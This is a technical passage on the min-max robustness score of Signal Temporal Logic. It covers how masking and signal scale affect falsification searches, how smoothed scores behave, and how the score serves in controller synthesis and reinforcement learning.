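Of the senses of "barely", critics of the score most often connect short duration with fragility. Mehdipour and colleagues support this connection by comparing two signals under the requirement F[1,4](S > 0.9). One signal exceeds 0.9 by 0.1 at all four samples, while the other does so only at sample 1 and fails at the rest. Both have a min-max score of 0.1. They observe that a disturbance larger than 0.1 at sample 1 makes the signal with one good sample violate the requirement, but not the signal with four.

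This is correct, but it depends on the disturbance affecting only that sample:

| What changes | One good sample | Four good samples |
|---|---|---|
| Every sample moves by less than 0.1, in any direction | satisfied | satisfied |
| Sample 1 drops by 0.2 | violated | satisfied |
| All four samples drop by 0.2 | violated | violated |
| The threshold rises from 0.9 to 1.1 | violated | violated |

The guarantee covers the first row. Its theorem measures a disturbance by the largest change at any instant, so a drop of 0.2 at one sample counts as being as large as a drop of 0.2 at all four. For either signal, the worst disturbance of a given size lowers all the samples together. Both signals violate the requirement once that drop exceeds 0.1, so the spike and the plateau are equally robust by this measure. Donzé and Maler note that the score also describes robustness to changes in the predicates'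 constants. Changing a threshold affects every instant, so a plateau offers no extra protection against a threshold that was set too low.

The plateau is safer when disturbances affect only some of the samples. Suppose each sample has an independent 10% chance of dropping by more than 0.1, and the failing samples are too low for noise to lift them above the threshold. The signal with one good sample fails 10% of the time. The signal with four good samples fails only when all four drop, which happens once in 10,000 cases. If instead a miscalibrated sensor has a 10% chance of lowering all the samples together by that much, both signals fail 10% of the time.

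Disturbances to a moving robot often fall between these two extremes. Mehdipour and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a robot had to visit one square region during steps 1 to 5 and another during steps 6 to 10. The plan that maximized a smooth approximation of the min-max score visited each region at a single step. The plan that maximized their average-based score spent two steps in the first region and three in the second. Both plans reached the center of each region, which is as far inside as a robot can get.

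The researchers then added random noise to the control inputs and ran 100 simulations. The plan with single-step visits failed 58% of the time, and the plan with longer visits failed 41% of the time. One likely reason the longer visits didn't prevent more failures is that the robot's position was the running sum of its control inputs, so an error at step 2 shifted the robot by the same amount at every later step. An error that moved it out of a region at one step therefore tended to keep it out at the next.

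A signal that satisfies a requirement briefly is more fragile than one that satisfies it on a long plateau mainly when errors are large and short-lived. You can't tell from the score or the duration of satisfaction which kind of error to expect.

### Missed samples and false readings

Everything so far assumes that the recorded signal includes the instants that matter. The guarantee compares two signals at the same instants, so if the recording has no sample at the critical time, the program scores a different signal. *GradSTL* (2025), which presents software for evaluating STL on irregularly sampled signals, warns that the choice of sample times can change whether a constraint is true even when the underlying behavior is the same.

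The direction of the error depends on the operator. Leaving out samples can't lower a minimum, so the score for a plain "always" requirement may be too high. Mehdipour and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that gets a positive score because it is clear of an obstacle at every sample, even though it passes through the obstacle between two of them. For "eventually", the score may be too low, because leaving out samples can't raise the maximum but can miss it, as with the spike that sampling below 15 Hz would miss. In a nested formula, the error can go either way.

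A limit on how fast the signal can change restricts what can happen between samples. Fainekos and Pappas derive conditions under which a positive score on the samples proves that the continuous signal satisfies the requirement. The conditions are that the signal cannot move further between samples than the score allows, and that the samples are close enough together to represent the time windows in the formula.

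In the five-sample drive, the speed was 91 km/h at second 1 and 97 km/h at second 2, and the requirement to stay at or below 100 km/h scored 3. A car that can gain or lose 20 km/h per second could have reached 104 km/h between those two samples. With ten samples per second, every instant would be within 0.05 seconds of a sample, so the speed could differ from the nearest recorded value by at most 1 km/h, and a score of 3 would rule out a violation.

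A recording can also contain events that never happened. *Signal Convolution Logic* (2018) criticizes both the min-max score and time robustness as very sensitive to glitches, which are occasional peaks caused by measurement errors. Suppose a robot never gets closer than 5 meters to its charger, but one faulty reading puts the distance at 0. The requirement that the robot eventually comes within 1 meter then scores 1, while the true score is −4. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which covers only errors smaller than the score, because the error here is 5 meters. For an "always" requirement, a glitch can make a safe recording look like a violation.

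## How does masking affect the search for failures?

A falsification program simulates the system, calculates the score, and uses it to choose the next input. Masking can't hide a violation that the program has already produced, because the sign of the score still gives the correct verdict. It causes difficulty earlier, while every run still passes, because many programs choose the next input using only the score of the whole formula.

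### Two limits in one requirement

Mehdipour and colleagues compared their average-based score with the min-max score on a standard simulation of a car with an automatic transmission. For 30 seconds, the engine speed must stay at or below 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) and the car's speed at or below 100. The only input is the throttle, which takes a new value from 0 to 80 every five seconds, so the search is over six numbers.

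The min-max score is the lowest value reached by either 4,000 − rpm or 100 − speed. In the run that minimized it, the engine broke its limit and the car also broke the speed limit after second 20, but only the engine's violation affected the score. For example, if the engine peaked at 4,700 rpm and the car at 112, the margins would be −700 and −12, so the score would be −700. It would be the same if the car had never gone faster than 60. The speed would have to exceed 800 to change the score.

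While both limits hold, the difference in magnitude has the opposite effect. If the engine peaks at 3,600 rpm and the car at 85, the margins are 400 and 15, and the score is the smaller one, 15. Engine speed doesn't affect the score until it is within 15 rpm of its limit. With these units, a search for the first violation therefore mostly follows the car's speed, while a search for the lowest possible score mostly follows the engine's.

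| | First violation | Lowest score found |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max score | 35 evaluations, 23 s | 107 evaluations, 49 s |
| Average-based score | 56 evaluations, 27 s | 138 evaluations, 54 s |

The search found a violation sooner with the min-max score, but it eventually found a more severe one with the average-based score, because that score counted every instant at which either quantity was over its limit. Mehdipour and colleagues argue that engineers should give more severe violations higher priority.

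The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because the average-based score used signals scaled to between −1 and 1, while the min-max score used the raw numbers. Severity was measured as the area by which the signals exceed their limits, which also favors the average-based score because it is close to what that score minimizes. If an engineer only wants to know whether a run broke both limits, scoring the two parts separately is enough. Calculating a min-max score took 0.34 milliseconds, while a complete evaluation, including the simulation, took between about 0.4 and 0.7 seconds on average.

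### The scale problem

*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) calls masking between signals of different magnitudes the "scale problem". Its example is the rule that whenever the engine runs above 4,000 rpm, the car must be moving faster than 20. In STL this is G[0,30](rpm ≤ 4,000 or speed > 20), and at each instant the "or" takes the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 2,500 rpm the engine's margin is 1,500, and no speed that a car can reach would change the maximum. If an engineer measures engine speed in revolutions per hour instead, the threshold becomes 240,000 and the margin 90,000. The change of units doesn't affect which inputs break the rule, but it changes the scores that guide the search.

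Which signal masks the other depends on the connective and on the signs of the margins:

| | Both margins positive | Both margins negative |
|---|---|---|
| "And" (minimum) | the signal with small numbers usually decides | the signal with large numbers usually decides |
| "Or" (maximum) | the signal with large numbers usually decides | the signal with small numbers usually decides |

If the signs differ, "and" takes the negative margin and "or" the positive one, whatever the units.

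To measure how masking affects a search, Zhang and colleagues multiplied one output of a simulated system by a power of ten, adjusted the threshold to match, and ran Breach, an established falsification tool, 30 times on each version. In one group of requirements, the car's speed must stay below a limit and its engine speed below 4,780 rpm for 30 seconds. They used five speed limits, ranging from 133 to 137, and the table gives the average number of successful searches across them. The margins in the second column come from a made-up run in which the car's speed peaks at 120, against a limit of 135, and its engine speed peaks at 4,700 rpm.

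| Speed multiplied by | Speed margin and engine margin | Breach, successes out of 30 | Bandit method, successes out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.15 and 80 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 15 and 80 | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| 10 | 150 and 80 | 0.4 | 27.6 |
| 1,000 | 15,000 and 80 | 0.2 | 28.0 |

Zhang and colleagues found that with the factor of 10, Breach failed because it kept trying to push the engine over 4,780 rpm, which no input to this model can do. The speed limit can be broken, and Breach searches for a way to break it when the speed margin is the minimum. This is almost always the case when speed is expressed in small numbers. With large numbers, the minimum is usually the engine margin, so Breach mostly tries to raise the rpm instead.

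This is why rescaling alone can fail. Speed is normally about a tenth or less of the size of engine speed in these units, so an engineer would multiply it by ten to make the two comparable. Doing so reduced Breach's success rate from 37% to about 1%. Making the numbers comparable doesn't show which part of a requirement the system can violate. The factor of 0.01 worked well, but only someone who already knew that speed was the weak point would have reason to choose it.

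The effect was smaller for other requirements. For a requirement that the car must exceed a certain speed whenever it is in third gear, Breach averaged between 15 and 30 successes across the four scales. For a requirement on an engine's mixture of air and fuel, it averaged between 5 and 17.

### Working on one part at a time

The last column of the table is for a method that never combines the two margins. Zhang and colleagues treat the choice between the parts as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide the plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might turn out to be better. Here each part of the formula is a machine, and a play is an attempt to make that part fail. For an "and" inside an "always", each round works as follows:

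1. The program chooses a part. In the more successful version of the method, it picks the part with the highest sum of its reward so far and a bonus, which is larger for parts that it has tried less often.
2. An optimizer proposes a new input, using only the earlier attempts on that part.
3. The program simulates the system and scores that part alone. A negative score ends the search, because one failed part is enough to break an "and".
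4. Otherwise the program updates the part's reward, which is the drop from its highest score to its latest score, divided by the highest score.

The division removes the units. If the engine margin has fallen from 3,000 to 2,400 revolutions per minute, its reward is 0.2. The reward is the same in revolutions per hour, where the margin has fallen from 180,000 to 144,000. If the speed margin has fallen from 60 to 30, its reward is 0.5, so the program would favor speed.

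An "or" needs one more step, because it is violated only when both parts fail at the same instant. The program therefore scores the chosen part only at instants when the other part already fails. In the engine and car speed example, it looks for the lowest car speed among the instants when the engine is above 4,000 rpm. This works only if each part is fairly easy to violate separately. If the engine never exceeds 4,000 rpm, the program has no instant at which to score the car speed.

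Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on 60 requirements in their original units, divided into 11 groups. In every group, it succeeded more often on average than Breach and took less time. They attribute this to exploration, since the method sometimes tries a part that looks unpromising while Breach always follows the minimum. The method handles only two parts joined by a single "and" or "or" inside an "always". ForeSee, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe among the current competition tools, applies a related idea to larger formulas. It uses numerical scores for a chosen sequence of subformulas and only true or false for the rest. A tree search chooses the sequence.

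### Keeping several scores

In *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks*, Peltomäki and Porres (2022) point out that simulations are usually slow and scores are quick to calculate, so a program can keep every requirement's score after each simulation instead of only the minimum. They describe an earlier algorithm, minBO, that fits a separate statistical model to each requirement's score. For each model, minBO finds the test with the greatest expected improvement, and it then runs the most promising of these tests.

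In its developers' experiments, minBO always did at least as well as a similar algorithm that received only the minimum. It did significantly better on two artificial problems and a simulated autopilot for the F-16 fighter jet, all of which had the scale problem. It did not do significantly better on the automatic transmission.

A drawback is that every requirement needs its own model. Peltomäki and Porres use neural networks in place of minBO's statistical models. To reduce the amount of training, they use another bandit method that, after a warm-up period, trains the network for only one requirement at each step. In their experiments, this could find violations in fewer simulations than training one network on the minimum or training all the networks at every step. They also warn that masking can persist after appropriate scaling, as happened with Breach in the table above.

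*Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (Sato, Waga and Hasuo, 2020) looks for inputs that satisfy a requirement, which is the same as falsifying its negation. In its example, a car must reach third gear within 30 seconds while its speed stays at or below 60 and its engine speed at or below a chosen limit. These demands conflict because reaching a higher gear usually takes a higher car speed or engine speed.

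Early in the search, all three parts may fail. The engine margin is then typically in the negative thousands, the speed margin in the negative tens, and the gear margin −1 or −2. The minimum equals the engine margin, so it doesn't help the search balance the three.

Sato and colleagues maximize the score of one part and treat the others as constraints, whose scores only have to be positive. This suits the task because a part that already holds gains nothing from a larger margin. Their algorithm compares inputs that break constraints by rank instead of score. An input that exceeds the engine limit by 900 rpm ranks ahead of one that exceeds it by 1,500 rpm, and this order is the same in any unit. In their experiments, the method found satisfying inputs more often than Breach did.

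### Adding the parts together

Another option is to keep a single score but let every part influence it. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues, 2019) tests an additive score that does this. If both parts of an "and" hold, with margins x and y, the score is 1/(1/x + 1/y), the formula for two resistors in parallel. If both fail, the sizes of the violations add up. If only one fails, the score depends only on that part. "Always" combines instants the same way, with a correction for the time between samples.

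For margins of 3 and 40, the additive score is 2.8. If the larger margin drops to 4, the additive score falls to 1.7, while the min-max score stays at 3. Small margins affect the additive score most, but a change in any part affects it as long as the whole "and" holds.

That sensitivity helps in some searches and hurts in others, as four samples of an "always" requirement, one second apart, show:

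| Margins | Min-max score | Additive score |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3, 1, 3, 1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 30, 30, 30, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 |

The signal in the second row twice comes close to failing, and only the additive score reflects this. The signal in the third row comes closest to failing, but its additive score is the highest of the three because its other margins are large. A search that minimized the additive score would move away from this signal. Eddeland and colleagues illustrate both situations with longer signals.

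Neither score was better overall in their experiments. The additive score did clearly better on four of the eight requirements for the transmission model, while the min-max score did clearly better on two others and on both requirements for a fuel controller. One of the four requirements that favored the additive score prescribes a gear for each of five time windows. Eddeland and colleagues think the additive score did better there because it reflects changes in all five parts at once.

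The additive score did not help with a delta-sigma modulator, a circuit that converts analog signals to digital ones. The requirement joined three parts with "and", and one of them was by far the easiest to violate. Eddeland and colleagues explain that information about the other two parts diluted the useful information about this one. Masking is harmless, or even helpful, when the part that decides the score is also the one the search can violate.

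The baseline scored every pass 100 and every violation −100, which reduces the search to random testing. For several requirements, it did as well as one of the other two scores. It did better than both on a small artificial system whose output becomes negative only when two inputs both exceed a threshold. Below the threshold, the output rises as the inputs rise, so minimizing either score leads the search away from the violation. Because this requirement contains only one predicate, the misdirection comes from how the system behaves rather than from masking between predicates.

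Addition doesn't solve the scale problem either. For an "or" whose alternatives both hold, the additive score is the sum of the margins. With an engine margin of 1,500 and a speed margin of 30, the sum is 1,530, so a change of a few units in speed barely affects it. Zhang and colleagues doubt that any fixed formula for combining the numbers would avoid this problem.

### Rules with a trigger

Many industrial requirements have the form "whenever a, then b", where a is a trigger and b the required response. A run in which the trigger never occurs satisfies such a requirement vacuously. Suppose a car must be moving faster than 20 whenever its engine exceeds 4,000 rpm. If the engine peaks at 3,400 rpm, the score is exactly 600 whether the car stands still or drives at 100.

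The same score of 600 can still be useful in a search. To lower it, the optimizer has to raise the engine speed, which is the first step toward a violation. If the car is moving at 40 when the engine passes 3,980 rpm, the speed margin of 20 becomes the larger of the two and sets the score. The optimizer then has to slow the car down to lower the score further. The min-max score thus directs the search first toward the trigger and then toward the response, provided that the trigger's margin has the larger numbers.

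In *Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic*, Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues give an example in which a change of units breaks this sequence. Whenever the pedal angle jumps by more than 10 degrees within 0.1 seconds, an engine controller must keep the ratio of air to fuel within 1% of 14.7 for the next two seconds. They started a search with a jump of 10.1 degrees, which triggers the requirement, and the min-max score guided the search to a violation.

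They then measured the pedal in full revolutions instead of degrees, which changed the threshold from 10 to 0.028. Whenever the pedal is still, it falls short of the trigger by the full threshold. In degrees, that margin of 10 was too large to be the minimum over the "always", but in revolutions the margin of 0.028 became the minimum. Changing the size of the jump doesn't affect the instants when the pedal is still, so the score was 0.028 in all 100 iterations and the search found no failures.

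Ferrère and colleagues solve this by having the engineer declare which signals are inputs and which are outputs. They then calculate two scores with the usual minima and maxima:

- **Output robustness** measures the outputs while holding the inputs fixed. A predicate about inputs alone counts as plus infinity if it holds and minus infinity if it fails.
- **Input vacuity** measures the inputs while allowing the outputs to take any value. A predicate that involves an output counts as 0.

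With the pedal expressed in revolutions, a search that minimized output robustness found a violation after 88 iterations. The pedal's units no longer mattered because the calculation used only whether the trigger was true or false.

Output robustness and input vacuity also help identify vacuous passes. In another run, the pedal jumped by 9.95 degrees, just short of the trigger, so the requirement placed no limit on the ratio. The ratio peaked at 14.767, 0.08 below the upper limit of 14.847, and the min-max score was 0.08. An engineer might mistake this score for the controller's safety margin. Output robustness was infinite, which indicates a vacuous pass, and input vacuity was 0.05, the extra pedal movement needed to reach the trigger.

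The distinction also affects how failures are scored. In an example from Ferrère and colleagues, a system must answer every request within two time units, and a request or answer counts only if its signal reaches 4. The requests reach 5, but the answers reach only 1. The min-max score is −1 because lowering the requests by 1 would remove the obligation to answer. Output robustness is −3 because the answers fall 3 short of the threshold.

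Output robustness also has a weakness as a guide for searches. It is infinite for every input that doesn't set off the trigger, so a search can't use it to tell which of those inputs comes closest to doing so. The search with the pedal avoided this problem by starting from a jump that was already large enough to set off the trigger. Otherwise, a search needs another way to reach the trigger. Ferrère and colleagues mention an earlier method that looks first for an input that sets off the trigger and then for a continuation that violates the response requirement.

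Peltomäki and Porres combine both stages in one score. One of their requirements for the transmission is that if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first four seconds. If the engine reaches 3,000 rpm, the run passes vacuously, and its score is the peak rpm divided by 3,000, minus 0.5. A peak of 3,600 rpm therefore scores 0.7. If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, the score is half the speed margin divided by 35, so a run with a top speed of 28 in the first four seconds scores 0.1. Every vacuous pass scores at least 0.5, and every other run scores at most 0.5.

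Using this score for three such requirements, their program found a violation in all 50 attempts, after 22.8 simulations on average. They compare this with a published figure of 68.7 for minBO, which they didn't rerun. They attribute the difference to the inputs their neural network proposes first, rather than to the score. Those inputs tend to be nearly constant, and nearly constant inputs break these requirements easily.

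Declaring inputs and outputs helps only if the trigger is an input. In the rule about engine speed and car speed, both signals are outputs of the car, so output robustness is the same as the min-max score. But Ferrère and colleagues' general definition allows any signal to be held fixed. If engine speed is held fixed, the score is the lowest car-speed margin among the instants when the engine is above 4,000 rpm. The bandit method of Zhang and colleagues calculates the same number when it works on the car-speed part of the rule.

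Ferrère and colleagues also tested a proprietary model of a car's hydrogen fuel cell system, with nearly 4,000 components. The trigger was a flag with the value 0 or 1. As they varied two controller settings, the min-max score was 0.5 for every pass and −0.5 for every violation, while output robustness varied with how well the system responded. But when they fixed the input and searched for settings that would break the requirement, they found none with either score.

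### The case for following the worst instant

An "always" requirement fails if it fails at one instant, so the instant closest to failure, called the critical time, is a sensible target for the search. Yaghoubi and Fainekos proved that, for plain safety requirements, moving the system closer to the nearest unsafe point at the critical time is certain to lower the score, whatever happens during the rest of the run. This is not guaranteed for a score that combines all the instants, because improvements at other instants can cancel out the change. The search can also use the critical time to decide when to push the system, which it cannot do from the score alone.

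Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested whether a large language model can use this information. Their program, LLM-Falsifier, asks the model for one input at a time, simulates it, and adds the result to the next prompt, which lists the ten most recent attempts. They compared four prompts, each of which adds to the one before:

1. numbered input values and the resulting min-max scores;
2. the names of the signals and the STL formula;
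3. values of the output signals at several times;
4. the critical time and the output values at that time.

The program with the full prompt, using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, ranked first on 14 of 21 requirements from the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, including two ties. Results were ranked by the number of successful runs, then by the average number of simulations. Each requirement got ten runs of up to 100 simulations, compared with up to 1,500 for the competition's tools.

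Only part of this success is evidence for the min-max score. On six of the 14 requirements, the model found a violation with its first input in every run, before it had received any score. For the requirement that speed stay at or below 120 for 20 seconds, the input names "throttle" and "brake" are enough to suggest full throttle and no braking.

A comparison of the third and fourth prompts isolates the critical time. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ran it with a smaller model, GPT-5 nano. By their ranking, adding the critical time improved the results on ten requirements, worsened them on three and made no difference on eight. These are some of the larger changes:

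| Requirement | Without the critical time | With the critical time |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission, engine and speed rule AT6a | 10 of 10 runs, 15.3 simulations | 10 of 10 runs, 9.7 simulations |
| Transmission, engine and speed rule AT6b | 10 of 10 runs, 14.2 simulations | 10 of 10 runs, 9.3 simulations |
| Chasing cars, CC5 | 4 of 10 runs, 49.5 simulations | 7 of 10 runs, 29.0 simulations |
| Chasing cars, CC4 | 3 of 10 runs, 50.0 simulations | no successful runs |
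| F-16 autopilot | 10 of 10 runs, 1.9 simulations | 10 of 10 runs, 3.2 simulations |

The overall pattern suggests a modest benefit, though with ten runs per prompt, some of these differences may be due to chance. Adding the signal names and the formula made a much bigger difference in some cases. For the speed limit of 120, it cut the average from 25.2 simulations to 1.4, and adding the critical time lowered it only slightly further, to 1.2.

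A search can also do well in the competition while pursuing the worst case. In the comparison by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, the tool FReaK had the best competition result on 20 of the 21 requirements. It learns a simplified linear model of the system and calculates which of the model's trajectories are least robust. The researchers mention no average-based score in describing the seven competing tools. One tool, ATheNA, combines automatically constructed scores with ones that engineers design by hand. ForeSee departs from the plain min-max score to deal with the scale problem, and it did not have the best result on any requirement. But these results are a weak test of whether masking matters, because some of the requirements limit only one signal and so have no other signal to mask.

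Following the critical instant stops helping when the score is flat. With GPT-5 mini, LLM-Falsifier never found a violation of two of the transmission requirements about gear changes, although FReaK found violations of both in every run. Gears are whole numbers, so the score stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 while the throttle and brake vary. There is still a critical instant, but a small change in the inputs usually doesn't change the gear at that instant, so the score stays the same.

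## What does a controller do when it maximizes this score?

An optimizer that maximizes the min-max score raises the critical margin until it reaches a limit, such as the size of a region, the strength of a motor, or another margin that has become equally low. Every plan that reaches this maximum is equally good by the score, whatever else it does.

### Many plans can share the best score

Mehdipour and colleagues give an example in which a robot moves on a 10-by-10 map for 15 steps. It must stay in its starting region during steps 1 to 5, visit region 1 between steps 6 and 10, visit region 2 between steps 11 and 15, and avoid an obstacle throughout. Region 2 is a square with sides of length 2, so every point in it is within 1 of an edge, and no plan can score more than 1.

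From the coordinates of the regions, a plan scores 1 if it meets four conditions:

- During steps 1 to 5, the robot is at least 1 inside the starting region.
- At one of the steps from 6 to 10, it is 1 or more from every edge of region 1.
- At one of the steps from 11 to 15, it is exactly at the center of region 2.
- At every step, it is at least 1 away from the obstacle.

The score doesn't constrain anything else the robot does. The robot could arrive early and wait, or pass through each region and leave at once, and it would get the same score as long as its motors allow the plan.

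Mehdipour and colleagues gave a linear model of this robot to Gurobi, a commercial solver that finds exact optima of mixed-integer problems. They show two different paths it found, both with a score of 1. The robot had full margin in region 1 only at step 10 and in region 2 only at step 15. These are the last steps the requirement allows, so if the robot ran one step late, both visits would lose their full margin.

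The min-max score is the same for such brief, late visits as for longer, earlier ones. An exact solver can stop as soon as it has proved that no plan scores higher, so which of the tied plans the engineer gets depends on how the solver searches.

A second objective can break the tie. Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis (2023), in *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic*, mention subtracting a multiple of the squared control inputs from the score. The optimizer then prefers the plan that takes less effort when two plans have equal scores, although a large multiple would also make it trade some robustness for less effort. This penalty lengthens a visit only if staying put takes less effort than moving on. Mehdipour and colleagues allow for a similar term but set its weight to zero to bring out the differences between the scores.

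### Smoothing spreads the derivative, but not far

Exact solvers of this kind need linear models, and in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the number of on-off variables. Many researchers therefore use gradient methods, which need useful derivatives. Pant and colleagues proposed replacing each minimum and maximum with a smooth formula called log-sum-exp. For margins a₁ to aₘ and a sharpness k, the formulas are:

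- smooth minimum = −(1/k) × ln(e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·aₘ))
- smooth maximum = (1/k) × ln(e^(k·a₁) + … + e^(k·aₘ))

As k grows, both approach the exact values. The derivative of the smooth minimum with respect to one margin aᵢ is e^(−k·aᵢ) divided by the sum of all such terms. These derivatives are positive and add up to 1, so they act as weights. An instant whose margin is a distance d from the critical one gets e^(−k·d) times the critical instant's weight:

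| Distance from the critical margin | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |

The smoothing depends only on the product of k and the distance, so the same k has a different effect in different units. If an engineer switches from meters to centimeters and leaves k at 10, the smoothing behaves as if k had been 1,000 in meters.

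Smoothing solves the problem of ties between margins by giving two equally low margins half the weight each, so an optimizer can raise both together. It also gives every instant a derivative above zero, but at a sharpness of 10, most of these derivatives are too small to affect the search.

In the two-region task from Mehdipour and colleagues' noise test, with deadlines at steps 5 and 10, gradient ascent on the smoothed score produced the plan with single-step visits. Each region is a square with sides of length 1, so this plan's exact score of 0.5 is the highest possible. Its smoothed score is 0.292.

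The formulas account for the difference if k is 10, the value the researchers give for a similar task. At the center of a square, all four edges are equally close, and the smooth minimum of four equal numbers is ln(4)/10 = 0.139 too low. The two visits are also equally good, which lowers the score by another ln(2)/10 = 0.069. Subtracting both from 0.5 gives 0.292, so the other steps contributed almost nothing.

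Yet the smoothed score is higher for longer visits. If the robot stays at a center for n steps, the smooth maximum for that visit rises by ln(n)/10. The robot can move up to 1.5 along each axis per step, so it could spend steps 2 to 5 at the first center and steps 7 to 10 at the second. That plan has a smoothed score of 0.431, which is higher than 0.292, but the optimizer didn't find it.

The weights may explain this. At a step when the robot is still 0.5 outside a region, its margin is 1 below the best margin, so that step gets about 0.005% of the critical step's weight. Moving the robot closer at that step barely changes the score. The step's weight reaches 5% of the critical step's only when its margin is within 0.3 of the best. The score's derivatives therefore give an optimizer almost no information about the value of a longer visit until the visit is already longer.

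### What smoothing does to the verdict

The smooth maximum of m values is at least as high as the exact maximum and exceeds it by at most ln(m)/k. Suppose a robot must eventually enter a region but is 0.1 outside it at all 20 samples in the window. With k = 10, the smoothed score is −0.1 + ln(20)/10, or about 0.2, which is positive even though the robot never enters the region. Pant and colleagues deal with this by requiring the smoothed score to exceed the largest possible error.

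*A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin, 2020) instead replaces the maximum with a weighted average of the values, with weights proportional to e^(k·aᵢ). An average can't exceed the largest value, so the 20 samples now score −0.1. The paper keeps log-sum-exp for the minimum, where it can only underestimate. If "not" applies only to predicates, the smoothed score never exceeds the exact one, so a positive score guarantees satisfaction.

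They tested both versions on a simulated robot that had to avoid an obstacle, visit a target and reach a goal from random starting positions. Plans found with their version had a mean exact score of 0.174, compared with −0.120 for plans found with log-sum-exp throughout. The negative mean implies that at least some of the log-sum-exp plans broke the requirement.

Low sharpness in the smoothed score makes some valid plans appear to fail. For example, a path that stays exactly 0.3 from a wall at 11 steps has a smoothed "always" score of 0.06 with sharpness k = 10, but −0.90 with k = 2. Yet low sharpness also produces longer visits. With k = 2, Gilpin and colleagues' robot spent several extra steps in its target and goal regions. For another task, which required passing through a narrow tunnel, they used k = 10 because an overly cautious score would have made the valid path appear to fail.

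To guarantee that the smooth minimum of m values is within ε of the exact minimum, k must be at least ln(m)/ε. An instant whose margin is ε above the critical one then gets at most 1/m of the critical instant's weight, or 1% with 100 samples. A smooth minimum with guaranteed accuracy is therefore almost as local as the exact one.

In falsification, the opposite error matters most, because a negative score must mean a real violation. Welikala and colleagues propose a smooth score with that property and a way to calculate error bounds for a whole formula before choosing k. In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues still listed log-sum-exp and the weighted average as the typical choices in software that differentiates the score.

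### How much the noise test proves

In the noise test, the plan with single-step visits failed 58% of the time and the plan with longer visits 41%, although both have an exact min-max score of 0.5. Plans with equal scores can therefore fail at substantially different rates. The test is weaker evidence against the smoothed score, because a plan with longer visits would have scored higher on it if the optimizer had found one.

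The task also favors longer visits because it contains only "eventually" goals, so each extra step in a region gives the robot another chance to succeed. If there were an obstacle nearby, staying longer would also increase the risk of a collision. The robot is a small linear system, and the only disturbance is Gaussian noise of unstated size on its controls.

Another limit is that the robot followed a fixed sequence of controls and couldn't correct its course. Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Learning based Policy Optimization for Temporal Logic Tasks*, measured how much correction can help. Their robot had to remain in each of two goal regions for five time steps and avoid an unsafe region. They trained a fixed control sequence and a neural network that reacts to the robot's current position, both by maximizing a smoothed min-max score, and ran each 1,000 times with noise:

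| | Fixed sequence succeeds | Network with feedback succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without noise | 3.7% | 65.4% |
| Trained with noise | 5.4% | 94.4% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable with 58% and 41% because the tasks and noise levels differ. But a controller that maximizes a smoothed min-max score can be reliable under noise if it receives feedback and was trained with noise. Replanning during execution is another way to provide feedback.

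### Training a network on the critical instant

Concentrating on one instant can also be an advantage. To train a network by gradient methods, a program has to multiply derivatives through every time step of the simulated run, and over hundreds of steps the product tends to shrink to nothing or explode. Hashemi and colleagues shorten the calculation by using only a sample of the steps:

1. The program simulates a run and finds the critical time and the critical predicate.
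2. It picks a random set of earlier steps, adds the critical time, and treats the network's outputs at all other steps as constants.
3. It adjusts the network to raise the critical margin.
4. If the score of the whole run doesn't improve, the program halves the adjustment, repeatedly if necessary.
5. If even a tiny adjustment fails, it uses a smoothed score, which draws on the whole run.

The last two steps are necessary because an adjustment can make a different predicate critical. In one example, the researchers change a controller's only parameter by less than 0.01, following the derivative of the critical margin, and the score drops from 8.09 to −6.15.

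They tested the method on a simulated drone that must avoid a building and land on a moving platform, in a run of 1,500 steps. In some versions the program could also use a rough guide path. All four versions in the table sample the time steps:

| Includes the critical time | Uses a guide path | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | positive score after 84 updates |
| yes | no | positive score after 107 updates |
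| no | yes | score still −0.74 after 300 updates |
| no | no | score still −1.32 after 300 updates |

In the fastest version, 71 of the 84 updates followed the critical margin, eight followed the smoothed score and five followed the guide path. Training stopped as soon as the score was positive, so the result supports using the critical instant to reach satisfaction but doesn't show how the drone would behave if training went on to maximize the score.

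### The score as a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to increase its total reward. Many of these methods need no equations for the system and no derivatives of its behavior. A min-max score describes a complete run, so the simplest way to use it is to give no reward until the last step and then give the run's score as the reward.

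The return for a whole episode is then the margin of one predicate at one instant. Suppose a robot has to visit regions A and B. On its first attempt, it comes within 1 meter of A and within 5 meters of B, so it scores −5. On its second, it enters A and again comes within 5 meters of B, but the score is still −5, so the robot receives no signal that it has improved.

Even when the score changes, the agent can't tell which action caused the change. If the critical time was step 40 of 100, the last 60 actions did not affect the critical margin, but they receive the same final reward as the first 40. The agent can separate useful actions from irrelevant ones only by comparing many episodes.

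Using the margin as the reward at every step would give more frequent feedback, but most algorithms add up rewards, and the sum can be higher for an unsafe run than for a safe one. A run with safety margins of 5, 5, 5 and −1 is unsafe because one margin is negative, yet its total is 14, while a safe run with margins of 3, 3, 3 and 3 has a total of only 12.

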